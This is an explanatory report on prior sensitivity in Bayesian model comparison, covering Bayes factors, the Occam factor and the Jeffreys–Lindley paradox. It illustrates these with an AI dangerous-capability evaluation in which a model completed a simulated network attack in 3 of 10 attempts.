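# Prior sensitivity in Bayesian model comparison, and whether frequentist methods avoid it

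## The ideas needed: statistical models, priors, Bayes factors and tests

Bayesian model comparison is a method for judging which of several statistical models the data support. Each model's score is the probability it gave to the observed data, averaged over the possible values of its unknown quantities. The weights in that average come from the prior, a probability distribution over those values that the analyst sets before seeing the data. The score therefore depends on the prior, sometimes heavily, even where the prior barely affects the estimates. This dependence is called prior sensitivity. Frequentist statistics, the tradition of significance tests and confidence intervals, evaluates procedures by how often they would go wrong over many repetitions. It requires no prior, so it appears to avoid this problem.

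Suppose evaluators give an AI system ten independent attempts at a dangerous task, and it succeeds in three. The people responsible would have tolerated a success rate of 5%. Is the system's true success rate 5%, or something else?

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take humans 20 hours. The count used here is a real result from that test: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, which the count of successes doesn't show. The 5% is an illustrative figure, not AISI's, and the calculations below on the 3-of-10 result are original to this report.

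The number of attempts is only ten mostly because of cost. Tasks that experts must build are expensive, so specialised benchmarks often hold only tens to hundreds of items, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Their examples include a contract-review dataset of 510 documents, with an estimated annotation cost of about $2 million, and FrontierMath, which has around 300 problems from more than 60 mathematicians, with fewer than three problems in some categories. Long runs are also expensive. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes data from The Last Ones with five independent runs and budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Studies of uplift, the increase in people's success at a task that comes from access to an AI system, need human participants. Researchers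 have to recruit and supervise each participant, and may get only a single success or failure from each.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Write θ for the AI system's success rate. If the attempts are independent and the rate stays the same throughout, the probability of any particular sequence with three successes and seven failures is

θ³ × (1 − θ)⁷.

When the data are held fixed and θ varies, this expression is the **likelihood**. It measures how well each possible rate accounts for the data. The likelihood is 0.0000873 at θ = 5% and peaks at 0.00222, about 25 times as high, at θ = 30%, the observed proportion.

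The likelihood gives the probability of the data given each rate. Finding the probability of each rate given the data also requires a **prior**, a probability distribution over θ from before the attempts. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. It is the Beta(1, 1) member of the beta family of distributions, where Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Tewari's lecture notes, *Discrete Binary Distributions* (2025), interpret a − 1 and b − 1 as pseudo-counts, the numbers of successes and failures the analyst acts as if they had already seen, which are both zero for the uniform prior.

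Bayes' theorem then gives the **posterior**, the distribution over θ after the data, as the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. With a beta prior, this means adding the number of successes to the first parameter and the number of failures to the second. Three successes and seven failures turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 33% and puts 95% of its probability between 11% and 61%. The range is wide because there were only ten attempts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this calculation as one of two simple ways to put error bars on a small evaluation.

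### The marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor

The posterior describes θ on the assumption that the statistical model is right. To compare two statistical models, the analyst needs each one's **marginal likelihood**, which is the probability it gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior. This is the number that the rescaling step divided by, and the data affect the comparison only through it. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, calls it the "evidence" and notes that people commonly ignore it when they fit a single model, because it doesn't affect which parameter values are plausible.

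Two hypotheses are in play:

- **H0**, the null hypothesis: the success rate is exactly 5%. A hypothesis like this, which fixes a parameter at one value, is a point null.
- **H1**, the alternative: the success rate is unknown, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

The prior in H1 is part of the hypothesis. MacKay defines a model as a prior on the parameters together with the predictions that each parameter value makes about the data. "The rate is something other than 5%" isn't a statistical model in this sense, because without a prior on the rate it assigns no probability to getting three successes in ten.

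For H0 there is nothing to average over, and the marginal likelihood is simply the likelihood at 5%:

0.05³ × 0.95⁷ = 0.0000873.

For H1 it is the average of θ³(1 − θ)⁷ over all rates from 0 to 1, which is the area under that curve. Mathematicians have a name for such areas. The beta function B(a, b) is the area under θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) between 0 and 1, and for whole numbers it equals (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!. So the marginal likelihood of H1 is

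B(4, 8) = 3! × 7! / 11! = 1/1320 = 0.000758.

The **Bayes factor** is the ratio of the two:

BF10 = 0.000758 / 0.0000873 ≈ 8.7.

The first subscript of a Bayes factor marks the hypothesis in the numerator, so BF10 values above 1 favour H1, the alternative. Here BF10 is 8.7, meaning the data were 8.7 times as probable under the uniform prior as under a fixed rate of 5%. Its inverse, BF01, is about 0.115.

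The calculation above used one particular sequence of successes and failures, but the ratio of marginal likelihoods is the same if only the count is known. Three successes can fall among ten attempts in 120 orders, so both marginal likelihoods are multiplied by 120. The probability of exactly three successes is then 1.05% under H0. Under H1 it is 1/11, or 9.1%, because a uniform prior on the rate makes all eleven possible counts, from zero to ten, equally probable. The count under H1 has a beta-binomial distribution, for which Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* gives the general formula: for y successes in n attempts under a Beta(p, q) prior, the marginal likelihood is the number of possible orders times B(y + p, n − y + q) / B(p, q).

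The 8.7 can also be calculated one attempt at a time. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, point out that a marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities predicted for each observation from the prior and the earlier data. Under H0 the predicted probability of a success is always 5%. Under H1 it starts at one half, and after s successes in m attempts it is (s + 1)/(m + 2). Suppose the seven failures came first. Their probability is 0.70 under H0 and only 0.125 under H1, so they favour H0 by a factor of 5.6. The three successes that follow have probability 0.000125 under H0 and 1/165, about 0.006, under H1, so they favour H1 by a factor of 48.5. Dividing 48.5 by 5.6 gives 8.7 again. In any other order, the individual attempts would contribute different factors, but the total would be the same.

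In an evaluation of this size, the outcome of a single attempt can change the Bayes factor a lot. With two successes instead of three, BF10 would have been 1.2, which is almost no evidence, and with four it would have been 94.

H1's spread-out prior also lowers its marginal likelihood. The data are 25 times as probable under H1's best-fitting rate, 30%, as under H0, but most of the prior is on rates that fit the data less well, so the average ratio is 8.7. The part of the marginal likelihood responsible for this reduction is called the Occam factor. A different prior on θ would give a different average, so the 8.7 depends on the uniform prior as well as on the three successes.

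### How much evidence is 8.7?

Kass and Raftery give two verbal scales. They adapt the first from Harold Jeffreys, who developed the method in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. On that scale, a BF10 between 3.2 and 10 is "substantial" evidence against the null, and one between 10 and 100 is "strong". On their own scale, 3 to 20 is "positive". So 8.7 is respectable but not overwhelming. They describe Jeffreys's categories as rough descriptions of scientific custom and say the right standard depends on the context, citing an argument that forensic evidence should reach odds of 1,000 to 1 to be enough for a conviction on its own.

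A Bayes factor can also provide evidence for a null hypothesis, which a significance test can't easily do. Kass and Raftery describe biologists who expected two proportions of mutant *E. coli* bacteria to be equal and found them approximately equal. A standard test did not reject equality, but the biologists knew that failing to reject a hypothesis isn't a measure of support for it, so they remained unsure whether their data supported equality.

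What a Bayes factor does not give is the probability that either hypothesis is true. For that the analyst also needs **prior odds**, the ratio of the probabilities of the two hypotheses before the data. Multiplying gives the **posterior odds**:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Someone who thought H0 and H1 equally probable before seeing the data ends with odds of 8.7 to 1 for H1, or a probability of 90%. Someone who had good reason to think the AI system was weak, and gave H1 prior odds of 1 to 19, ends with odds of 0.46 to 1, or a probability of 31%. They disagree about which hypothesis is more probable even though they saw the same data and agree on the Bayes factor.

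Tewari works through a similar case with a coin that lands heads twice in ten tosses. This result is about twice as probable under a "bent" coin, with a uniform prior on its probability of heads, as under a fair one. But he gives the fair coin a prior probability of 80%, so its posterior probability is still about two thirds.

Two kinds of prior are easy to confuse. The prior odds concern which hypothesis is true, and they are not part of the Bayes factor. The prior on θ is part of H1 and helps determine the Bayes factor. Readers can combine a reported Bayes factor with their own prior odds, but the result still depends on the prior on θ used to compute it.

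### The p-value

A significance test can use the same counts without H1's prior. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, informally defines the **p-value** as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the value observed. Here the model is H0, the summary is the number of successes, and "at least as extreme" means three or more. At a success rate of 5%, the probabilities of zero, one and two successes in ten attempts are 0.599, 0.315 and 0.075. Subtracting the unrounded probabilities from 1 gives a p-value of 0.0115, or about 0.012.

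Any rate below 5% would give an even smaller p-value, so the p-value for 5% also applies to the broader hypothesis that the rate is at most 5%. An evaluator who follows the usual convention of rejecting a null when p is below 0.05 would reject this hypothesis.

But 0.012 is not the probability that the rate is 5%, because the calculation assumes that rate. With even prior odds and a uniform prior under H1, the posterior probability of H0 is about 10%, roughly nine times the p-value. Lancaster University's notes give a similar example, in which a coin lands heads in nine of ten tosses. The p-value for a fair coin is about 0.02, while the posterior probability that the coin is fair, again from even prior odds, is about 10%.

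Wasserstein and Lazar also warn against other readings of the p-value. It doesn't measure the size of an effect, so an evaluator can't tell from a p-value of 0.012 whether the success rate is nearer 10% or 60%. A large p-value isn't evidence for the null, since many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well. This matters a great deal for safety evaluations, where evaluators usually hope to find that the AI system can't do something. The p-value also doesn't measure the test's power, which is how often the test would detect a real capability.

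### Estimation, comparison and decision

A lot of confusion about these methods comes from using the answer to one question as the answer to another. Estimation is about the size of the success rate, which the posterior puts at around 33%, and probably between 11% and 61%. Comparison is about which hypothesis the data favour, and here they favour H1 over H0 by 8.7 to 1. Decision is about what to do, which neither the estimate nor the comparison settles.

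Estimation and comparison can seem to contradict each other. Under the Beta(4, 8) posterior, the probability that the rate is 5% or lower is only 0.16%, yet the comparison, starting from even odds, left the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 5% with a probability of 10%. Both figures are correct, but they rest on different priors. The comparison put half of the prior probability on the single value 5%, whereas the uniform prior gave every single value zero probability. Whether to give 5% its own share of the prior probability depends on whether "exactly 5%" is a serious hypothesis about the AI system or just a cutoff somebody chose. A tolerance threshold is usually just a cutoff, in which case the estimate is probably closer to what the evaluator wanted to know.

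MacKay separates both kinds of inference from decision theory, which uses the probabilities to choose the action with the smallest expected loss. The losses themselves must come from somewhere other than the data. For example, the sceptic who started with odds of 1 to 19 ended with a 31% probability for H1. Suppose, for simplicity, that releasing the AI system without safeguards is a mistake if H1 is true, and that adding safeguards is a mistake if H0 is true. Adding safeguards is then the better choice whenever the loss from the first mistake is more than 2.2 times the loss from the second, even though the sceptic still thinks H0 is more probable. For a dangerous capability, that ratio could easily be in the hundreds.

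## How the width of the prior changes the comparison

The Bayes factor of 8.7 for three successes in ten attempts came from a uniform prior on success rates from 0 to 100%. Suppose the evaluators had instead ruled out rates above 50% beforehand and used a uniform prior from 0 to 50%. The posterior mean would fall only from 33% to 30%, but the Bayes factor would rise from 8.7 to 15.4. The narrower prior has twice the density between 0 and 50%, and that range contains 89% of the area under the likelihood, so the average likelihood rises by a factor of 1.77.

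### The Occam factor

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), explains this effect by approximating the marginal likelihood as the height of a peak times its width. The marginal likelihood is the area

∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ,

where L(θ) is the likelihood and π(θ) is the density of the prior. The Laplace approximation finds this area in four steps:

1. With informative data, the likelihood has a narrow peak at the best-fitting value, θ̂, and is close to zero elsewhere. A prior that varies slowly is nearly constant across the peak, so π(θ̂) can replace π(θ) and come outside the integral.
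2. Near the peak, the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a parabola: ln L(θ) ≈ ln L(θ̂) − (θ − θ̂)²/(2s²). There is no first-order term because the slope at the peak is zero. The curvature at the peak determines s, and a sharper peak means a smaller s.
3. Undoing the logarithm gives a normal curve with height L(θ̂) and standard deviation s. The area under this curve is L(θ̂) × s√(2π).
4. If the prior is uniform over a range of width W, then π(θ̂) is 1/W.

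Putting these together,

marginal likelihood ≈ L(θ̂) × s√(2π)/W.

The marginal likelihood is the best-fit likelihood multiplied by the **Occam factor**, which is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, W. The width of the posterior here means s√(2π), or about 2.5 times the posterior standard deviation s. As long as the prior still covers the peak, doubling W halves the marginal likelihood but doesn't change the best fit and barely changes the posterior.

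For the ten attempts, s is √(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.145, so the posterior width is 0.36. The prior width is 1, so the Occam factor is also 0.36. The data are 25 times as probable at a rate of 30% as at 5%, and multiplying by the Occam factor gives a Bayes factor of about 9.3. The exact Occam factor is 0.34, which gives the 8.7 found earlier. The approximation is 7% too high because a likelihood from ten attempts isn't quite a normal curve.

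MacKay suggests thinking of a model as a collection of equivalent submodels, only one of which remains plausible given the data. The Occam factor is the inverse of the number of submodels. Here the model has about three submodels, each covering roughly a third of the possible rates.

The approximation needs a single, fairly symmetrical peak. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses mν* (Hergt, Handley and colleagues, 2021) gives a version that is exact for any shape. The log marginal likelihood equals the average log likelihood over the posterior, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how much the data compressed the prior into the posterior. For the ten attempts, the average log likelihood is −6.55 and the divergence is 0.64, which gives −7.19, the logarithm of H1's marginal likelihood of 1/1320. The divergence is a smaller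 penalty than the logarithm of MacKay's Occam factor, because the average log likelihood is already below the best fit.

### Several parameters, and parameters the data leave alone

If a model has several parameters and the data determine each one separately, the same steps apply to each, and the Occam factor is the product of the ratios. Three parameters with priors ten times as wide as their posteriors give a factor of 1/1,000. When the estimates are correlated, the factor compares volumes instead. MacKay's formula for k parameters is

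Occam factor ≈ π(θ̂) × (2π)^(k/2) / √det A,

where A is the matrix of curvatures of the log posterior at its peak and det A is its determinant. If all K parameters have the same posterior width δx and prior width Δx, this becomes (δx/Δx)^K, the form in *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014).

Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, test their software on a problem with ten parameters, where the data determine each parameter to within about 0.0002. Hu and McEwen start with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on each parameter, then replace it with priors of standard deviation 0.032 or less. At 0.032 the posterior is practically unchanged, but these widths imply that the marginal likelihood rises by a factor of about 31 for each parameter, or about 10¹⁵ for all ten.

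The penalty also grows with the amount of data. The posterior width shrinks as 1/√n while the prior width stays fixed, so each additional parameter that the data can measure multiplies the penalty by a factor proportional to √n. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) shows this for polynomial models. BIC, a default criterion for comparing models, retains this dependence on n.

Adding a parameter that the data don't constrain leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged. If a second parameter, φ, doesn't affect the probability of the data, the marginal likelihood is the same integral over θ multiplied by the total probability of the prior on φ, which is 1. The posterior for φ is as wide as its prior, so the ratio of their widths is also 1. *Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology, notes that the comparison therefore doesn't penalize unmeasured parameters,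 so whether they are needed remains open until better data are available. For parameters that the data partly constrain, MacKay uses a number from 0 to 1 to measure how strongly the data determine each one relative to the prior.

Hergt and colleagues compared the standard cosmological model, which sets a parameter r to zero, with an extended model that lets r vary. The parameter measures how much of the early universe's perturbations took the form of gravitational waves, and measurements of the cosmic microwave background keep it below roughly 0.06. With a uniform prior on r from 0 to 1, the data disfavoured the extended model by about 20 to 1, close to the ratio of the prior's width to the range the data allow (1 to 0.06). With a prior uniform on the logarithm of r, from 10⁻⁵ to 1, the two models came out about equally probable, because most of that prior is on values too small for the data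 to distinguish from zero.

Extending this second prior down to 10⁻¹⁰ barely changed the comparison but lowered the 95% upper limit on r, so the estimate was more sensitive than the comparison to this choice. The usual pattern, in which a wide prior changes the comparison but not the estimate, holds when the data constrain a parameter well from both above and below.

### A normal mean and a point null

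A uniform prior on a success rate can't spread beyond 0 and 1, but a prior on the mean of a normal distribution can be arbitrarily wide. Suppose we have n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². H0 sets μ to zero, and H1 gives μ a normal prior centred at zero with variance τ².

The sample mean, x̄, contains all the information about μ. Under H0 it has variance σ²/n. Under H1 there is also uncertainty about μ, so the variance is σ²/n + τ². Let g = nτ²/σ², so that the variance under H1 is 1 + g times the variance under H0. Dividing one normal density at x̄ by the other gives

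BF01 = √(1+g) × exp(−(z²/2) × g/(1+g)),

where z = x̄√n/σ is the distance of the sample mean from zero in standard errors. The square root of g is the standard deviation of the prior, also in standard errors. When g is large, √(1+g) is close to this prior width and acts as the inverse of the Occam factor. The exponential reflects how much better H1 can fit, and it never falls below exp(−z²/2).

The table shows original calculations from the formula for z = 2.5, which has a two-sided p-value of 0.012, about the same as the p-value from the ten attempts. The posterior columns assume H1 is true and are in units of standard errors.

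| g | Prior standard deviation (standard errors) | BF10 | BF01 | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 1.25 | −0.14 to 2.64 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.19 | 2.27 | 0.40 to 4.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 2.48 | 0.53 to 4.43 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 2.50 | 0.54 to 4.46 |

Between the last two rows, the posterior mean moves by about 0.02 standard errors, so the choice of prior makes almost no difference to the estimate of μ. The Bayes factor, however, changes by a factor of almost ten and switches from favouring H1 to favouring H0. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of H0 rises from 31% to 81%.

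Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves that this kind of switch is possible whenever z is above 1 or below −1. BF01 starts at 1 when g is zero, falls to a minimum at g = z² − 1, and then rises without limit. It passes 1 again at a single "flip point", where (1+g) × ln(1+g) = z²g. For z = 2.5, the flip point is at g ≈ 511, a prior standard deviation of about 23 standard errors. The minimum is at g = 5.25, where BF10 is 5.5, so no normal prior centred at zero can give a Bayes factor above 5.5 against the null for this result. Similar bounds over all priors are useful when reporting sensitivity.

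Lovric regards the flip as a conflict inside Bayesian inference, with two analysts reaching opposite conclusions from the same data about the same hypotheses. His leading example shows a weaker disagreement. With z = 2 and 50 observations of unit variance, BF01 is 0.83 for a prior standard deviation of 0.8 and 1.47 for one of 1.5. These values fall on either side of 1, but both are almost no evidence for either hypothesis. His example with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96 is more troubling. BF01 is 0.62 for a prior standard deviation of 0.05 and 20.7 for one of 2, so one analyst has no real evidence either way and the other has strong evidence for the null.

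It is also open to dispute whether Lovric's two analysts tested the same hypotheses. MacKay counts the prior as part of the model and encourages analysts to try several priors and compare them. By his definition, the two analysts tested different alternatives, so their different answers don't contradict each other. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it only helps readers who know which alternative was tested, and "the data favour the null over a non-zero mean" leaves out the prior that specifies it.

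### Bartlett's result and Lindley's

The sample size and the prior variance enter g only as a product, so g can grow because the prior gets wider or the sample gets larger. The two cases give different results, but discussions of the "Jeffreys–Lindley paradox" often conflate them.

In Bartlett's result, BF01 grows without limit as the prior widens and the data stay fixed, even if the sample mean is far from zero (*The Bayesian Way*, 2025). The table above shows this if every row has the same sample size. However, only a very wide prior can reverse a strong result. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, uses the approximation BF01 ≈ (τ√n/σ) × exp(−z²/2). Under this formula, the prior standard deviation must exceed 90 standard errors to reverse a result at z = 3, and about 270,000 to reverse one at z = 5. According to Cousins, some particle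 physics experiments have scales far enough apart for a reversal at z = 4.

In Lindley's result, the prior and the p-value stay fixed while the sample grows. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's paradox*, considers a prior with the same variance as a single observation, so that g = n. At z = 1.96, where the p-value is 0.05, a sample of 16,818 gives a BF01 of 19. If the prior odds are even, the null has a posterior probability of 95%. A significance test could reject the null at the 5% level on the same data.

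The numbers look less strange when we consider the size of the effect. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches* (2019) points out that if z stays fixed while n increases, the sample mean must shrink as 1/√n. With 16,818 observations, a z of 1.96 corresponds to a sample mean of only 0.015 standard deviations. H1's prior put most of its probability on means dozens of times larger than that. A mean of exactly zero predicts such a small result much better, though not perfectly.

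In an actual experiment, z also wouldn't stay at 1.96 as the sample grew. Robert notes that if the null is true, z keeps varying around zero and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the null is false, z grows with the sample, and both the p-value and BF01 go to zero. He concludes that a fixed z in ever larger samples has no statistical interest. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) agrees that the probability of a true Lindley disagreement vanishes as the sample grows, but adds that such a disagreement can still be fairly likely by chance at the actual size of a given experiment. So the limiting argument doesn't help someone who has one large sample and a p-value of 0.04. But it suggests that a fixed 5% significance level means something different in large samples, which is a problem for significance tests too.

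Cousins recounts that Jeffreys noticed in 1939 that Bayes factors and p-values depend differently on sample size, but expected little practical difference. Lindley demonstrated the conflict clearly in 1957 using a prior that was constant over an interval, but he left the interval's length out of the formula. Bartlett pointed out the omission the same year and observed that including the length made the null's posterior probability "much more arbitrary".

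Replacing the point null with a narrow interval doesn't remove either result. Cousins shows that the paradox requires the null to be narrow compared with the measurement error, and the measurement error to be small compared with the width of the alternative's prior. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) also finds that Lindley's effect can distort the posterior probability of a small interval around zero at small to moderate sample sizes. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) instead uses priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, which makes the Bayes factor independent of n and removes the paradox. But the analyst then has to accept those priors as a description of the alternative.

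### Why improper priors fail

Someone who wants to avoid choosing τ might let it go to infinity. The resulting prior has the same density c for every real value of μ. Its total probability is infinite for any positive c, so c is arbitrary. Statisticians call such a prior improper.

A flat prior over an unbounded range has a constant density c, whose value is arbitrary. This usually causes no trouble for estimation, because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. The posterior for a normal mean is then an ordinary normal distribution centred on x̄. In model comparison, the marginal likelihood of H1 is c multiplied by the area under the likelihood, but H0 has no unknown parameter and so no c to cancel it. The Bayes factor can therefore be any positive number, depending on the choice of c. Even a change of units can alter it. Densities of 1 per metre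 and 1 per centimetre are both flat, but they give Bayes factors that differ by a factor of 100.

An improper prior leaves the Bayes factor undefined, whereas in Bartlett's result the prior is always proper and the Bayes factor is well defined, however large. Using a proper prior with a huge variance instead doesn't solve the problem. Changing its standard deviation from a thousand to a million changes the Bayes factor about a thousandfold, and analysts who pick such numbers to express ignorance rarely have a reason to choose one over the other.

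Parameters that appear in both models, such as an unknown noise level, are an exception. If both models give such a parameter the same improper prior, its arbitrary constant c appears in both marginal likelihoods and cancels in the Bayes factor. Jeffreys already did this. Robert accepts it as convenient but says that calling the two constants "the same" has no mathematical or statistical justification.

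### What more data can fix

In estimation, the influence of any reasonable prior fades as the sample grows. The posterior mean in the normal example is x̄ × g/(1+g), and g increases with the sample size, so the fraction approaches 1 for any value of τ. Two analysts with different priors therefore converge on the same estimate.

The two analysts' Bayes factors don't converge in the same way. The Occam factor contains the prior density at the best-fitting value. More data can shift that value, but the density stays in the formula. So for large samples, the ratio of their Bayes factors settles at the ratio of their prior densities at the true value. Cousins suggests that this surprises people because textbooks often introduce the Bayes factor as the part of the calculation that comes from the data and confine the subjective part to the prior odds.

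Suppose one analyst uses a prior standard deviation of 0.5σ and another uses 5σ, and the sample mean is 0.25σ. With 100 observations, the first finds a BF10 of 4.0 and the second a BF01 of 2.2, so they disagree about which hypothesis the data favour. With 1,000 observations and the same sample mean, their BF10 values are about 2.1 trillion and 240 billion. The Bayes factors differ by a factor of almost nine in both cases, but with the larger sample both analysts overwhelmingly favour the alternative. When the null is false, the evidence against it grows exponentially with the sample size, so a constant factor soon becomes too small to change the conclusion.

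When the null is true, the evidence builds up much more slowly, because BF01 grows only as √n. If the sample mean is exactly zero, 100 observations give the first analyst a BF01 of 5.1 and the second one of 50. The first would need about 100 times as much data to reach 50. Prior sensitivity is therefore hardest to overcome with more data when the conclusion favours the null.

### A narrow prior in the wrong place

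A concentrated prior can distort the comparison more than a diffuse one. Suppose the evaluators in the ten-attempt example reason that an AI system with the necessary skills will almost always succeed, so they give H1 a Beta(18, 2) prior, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The marginal likelihood of three successes and seven failures in a particular order is now B(21, 9)/B(18, 2) = 0.0000038 under H1. Under H0, which sets the success rate at 5%, it is still 0.0000873.

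BF01 is therefore 23. The evaluators would report strong evidence for the harmless hypothesis about a system that completed the dangerous task three times in ten. The uniform prior gave 8.7 to 1 against that hypothesis. Neither a rate of 5% nor one near 90% describes the data well, but the Bayes factor compares only these two hypotheses, and it favors 5% because failures are common at that rate and rare near 90%.

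This prior also changes the estimate, which a diffuse prior would not have done. The posterior mean is 70%, more than double the observed proportion. *Bayes in the sky* separates this kind of conflict between prior and data from the Occam factor. Its approximation for the marginal likelihood includes an extra exponential term that shrinks as the prior pulls the posterior away from the best fit.

Concentrating the prior too tightly around the null causes a different problem, because H1 then makes nearly the same predictions as H0. With a prior standard deviation of a tenth of a standard error, even a result at z = 5 gives a BF10 of only 1.1. The analyst would conclude that the data can't distinguish the hypotheses, although the same data would strongly favor a different alternative over the null. A narrow prior helps only if there is reason to expect the parameter to lie in the range where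 the prior is concentrated.

### Is it a paradox?

Robert doesn't consider Bartlett's version paradoxical. As the prior widens, the probability it gives to any region compatible with the data goes to zero. The only definite information left is that the parameter might equal the null value, so the comparison favors the null. He argues that an analyst who has no idea what the alternative predicts shouldn't choose it. The alternative should also be realistic because a Bayesian who rejects the null has to continue the analysis with the model that replaced it. Robert's main conclusion is that improper priors need special caution in tests of point nulls, but he doesn't want to ban them. He suggests replacing the Bayes factor with scores that don't depend on the arbitrary constant c.

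This defence of the method is convincing, but it leaves most of the original problem unsolved. The priors with g = 100 and g = 10,000 in the table are both proper, yet they favour different hypotheses. Caution about improper priors doesn't help the analyst decide which is realistic.

In *On the mathematics of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, Villa and Walker (2017) treat the paradox as simple mathematics and have little patience for philosophical discussion of it. They take a single observation with unit variance and ask whether an infinite τ could be used if the null's prior probability shrank as τ grew. Whatever the data, the null's posterior probability goes to 1 if its prior probability shrinks more slowly than 1/τ, and to 0 if it shrinks faster. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, the null ends up with a prior probability of zero but a positive posterior probability, which is incoherent.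 Robert proposed a rule of this last kind in 1993. He calls it flawed in his 2013 paper, though for a different reason. It relies on the prior density at a single point, and that density can be changed without changing the distribution.

So τ has to be finite, and Villa and Walker choose it to give a specified error rate. The analyst rejects the null when its posterior probability is below 5%, and sets τ so that a true null is rejected 5% of the time. Together with their rule for the null's prior probability, this gives τ = 2.11. At that value, the null's prior probability is about 10%, calculated from their formula. Raising both the cutoff and the error rate to 40% gives τ = 0.51. The analyst's choice of these two values therefore determines the prior.

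Villa and Walker claim that Bayesian methods contribute nothing to this problem. In their example, the null's posterior probability falls below a threshold exactly when the observation is far enough from zero, so any Bayesian rule is also a classical test with some error rate. That's correct for a single observation, but it doesn't settle how the error rate should change with sample size, which is the question in Lindley's version. On that question, they suggest only that the posterior threshold should rise towards one half as the sample grows.

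## Choosing an informed prior and reporting how much depends on it

Computing a Bayes factor requires choosing a prior of some finite width, and a different width can reverse the conclusion. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw in the method, but either way the analyst has to find a defensible prior and report how much the result depends on it.

### Is the sensitivity a fault?

In *Prior sensitivity in theory testing*, Vanpaemel (2010) argues that sensitivity to the prior is a good thing, at least for models whose parameters stand for psychological variables, such as the rate of forgetting in a model of memory. Theory often implies that some values of such a variable are likely, others unlikely and others impossible. The modeller expresses this in the prior, so Vanpaemel counts the prior as part of the model, just like the equation. Two theories may share an equation but predict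 very different rates of forgetting, and a score that ignored the prior couldn't help anyone choose between them.

Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, regard the same property as a failure. They compare two models of a yes-or-no outcome, one with a slope for some predictor and one without, where the slope should be around 1 in size. Changing the standard deviation of the slope's prior from 10 to 1,000 shifts the Bayes factor about 100-fold but has essentially no effect on the estimates. Both values just mean "wide", and neither represents a belief about the slope. Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, quote a blunter objection from a textbook by Gelman and others, that the marginal likelihood depends on aspects of the model that are "typically assigned arbitrarily and are untestable from data".

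Yao and Gelman accept some Bayes factors. If the question is whether a suspect was at the scene of a crime, they see nothing wrong with averaging over the unknown properties of the surveillance data. They also concede that physicists usually understand their units well enough to set a prior to within an order of magnitude. But even smaller discrepancies multiply across parameters. If one model has ten extra parameters and two analysts' priors on each differ in width by a factor of two, their Bayes factors can differ by a factor of about 1,000.

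Vanpaemel's argument holds for a particular comparison only if the theory constrains the parameter enough that two people who hold the theory would write down similar priors. They also have to count a bad score against the theory rather than adjust the prior afterward. Yao and Gelman's objection applies only if the prior's width was chosen by convention or convenience and no other evidence bears on it. That is often true, but "untestable" is too strong when researchers have measured similar quantities elsewhere. For example, they can use the success rates on thirty comparable tasks to estimate how widely such rates vary, which they couldn't do with a single rate.

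According to Thorngren and colleagues, astronomers who detect planets from the motion of their stars have thought hard about their priors and can use Bayes factors with confidence, but those who model the planets' atmospheres mostly lack well-motivated priors. To show the danger, Thorngren and colleagues tested simulated data for a trend. The Bayes factor in favour of a trend was 2,465 when the priors had standard deviations of 2 and 9.9 when they had standard deviations of 1,000, although the posteriors were largely the same.

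Much of the dispute is therefore about which situation is typical. Both sides consider a Bayes factor useless if it is computed from a prior that nobody believes. People who evaluate AI systems are usually somewhere in between. They have no theory that predicts success rates, but they often have results from earlier AI systems or similar tasks.

### Stating what the hypothesis predicts

The first step is to work out what effect sizes the hypothesis predicts. Lee and Vanpaemel (2018), in *Determining informative priors for cognitive models*, suggest looking to theory, logic, earlier data and expert judgement. In one of their examples, people try to identify stimuli shown too briefly to notice. Some people only guess, so they are right half the time. For the others, the researchers considered three possibilities: any accuracy between 50% and 100% is equally likely, few people exceed about 70%,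 or everyone is perfect. They thought only the first two were reasonable, so they set an upper limit of 1 on a variance parameter in their model.

Logic can rule out other priors. For example, a prior on response times should lead to the same conclusion whether the experimenter records seconds or milliseconds. The earlier data used to set a prior can come from the same study. In one memory study that Lee and Vanpaemel describe, the researchers fitted a model with vague priors to data from the first half of the participants, then used the results to set the priors for the second half. This is impractical for an evaluator with ten attempts, because using five to set the prior would leave only five for the comparison.

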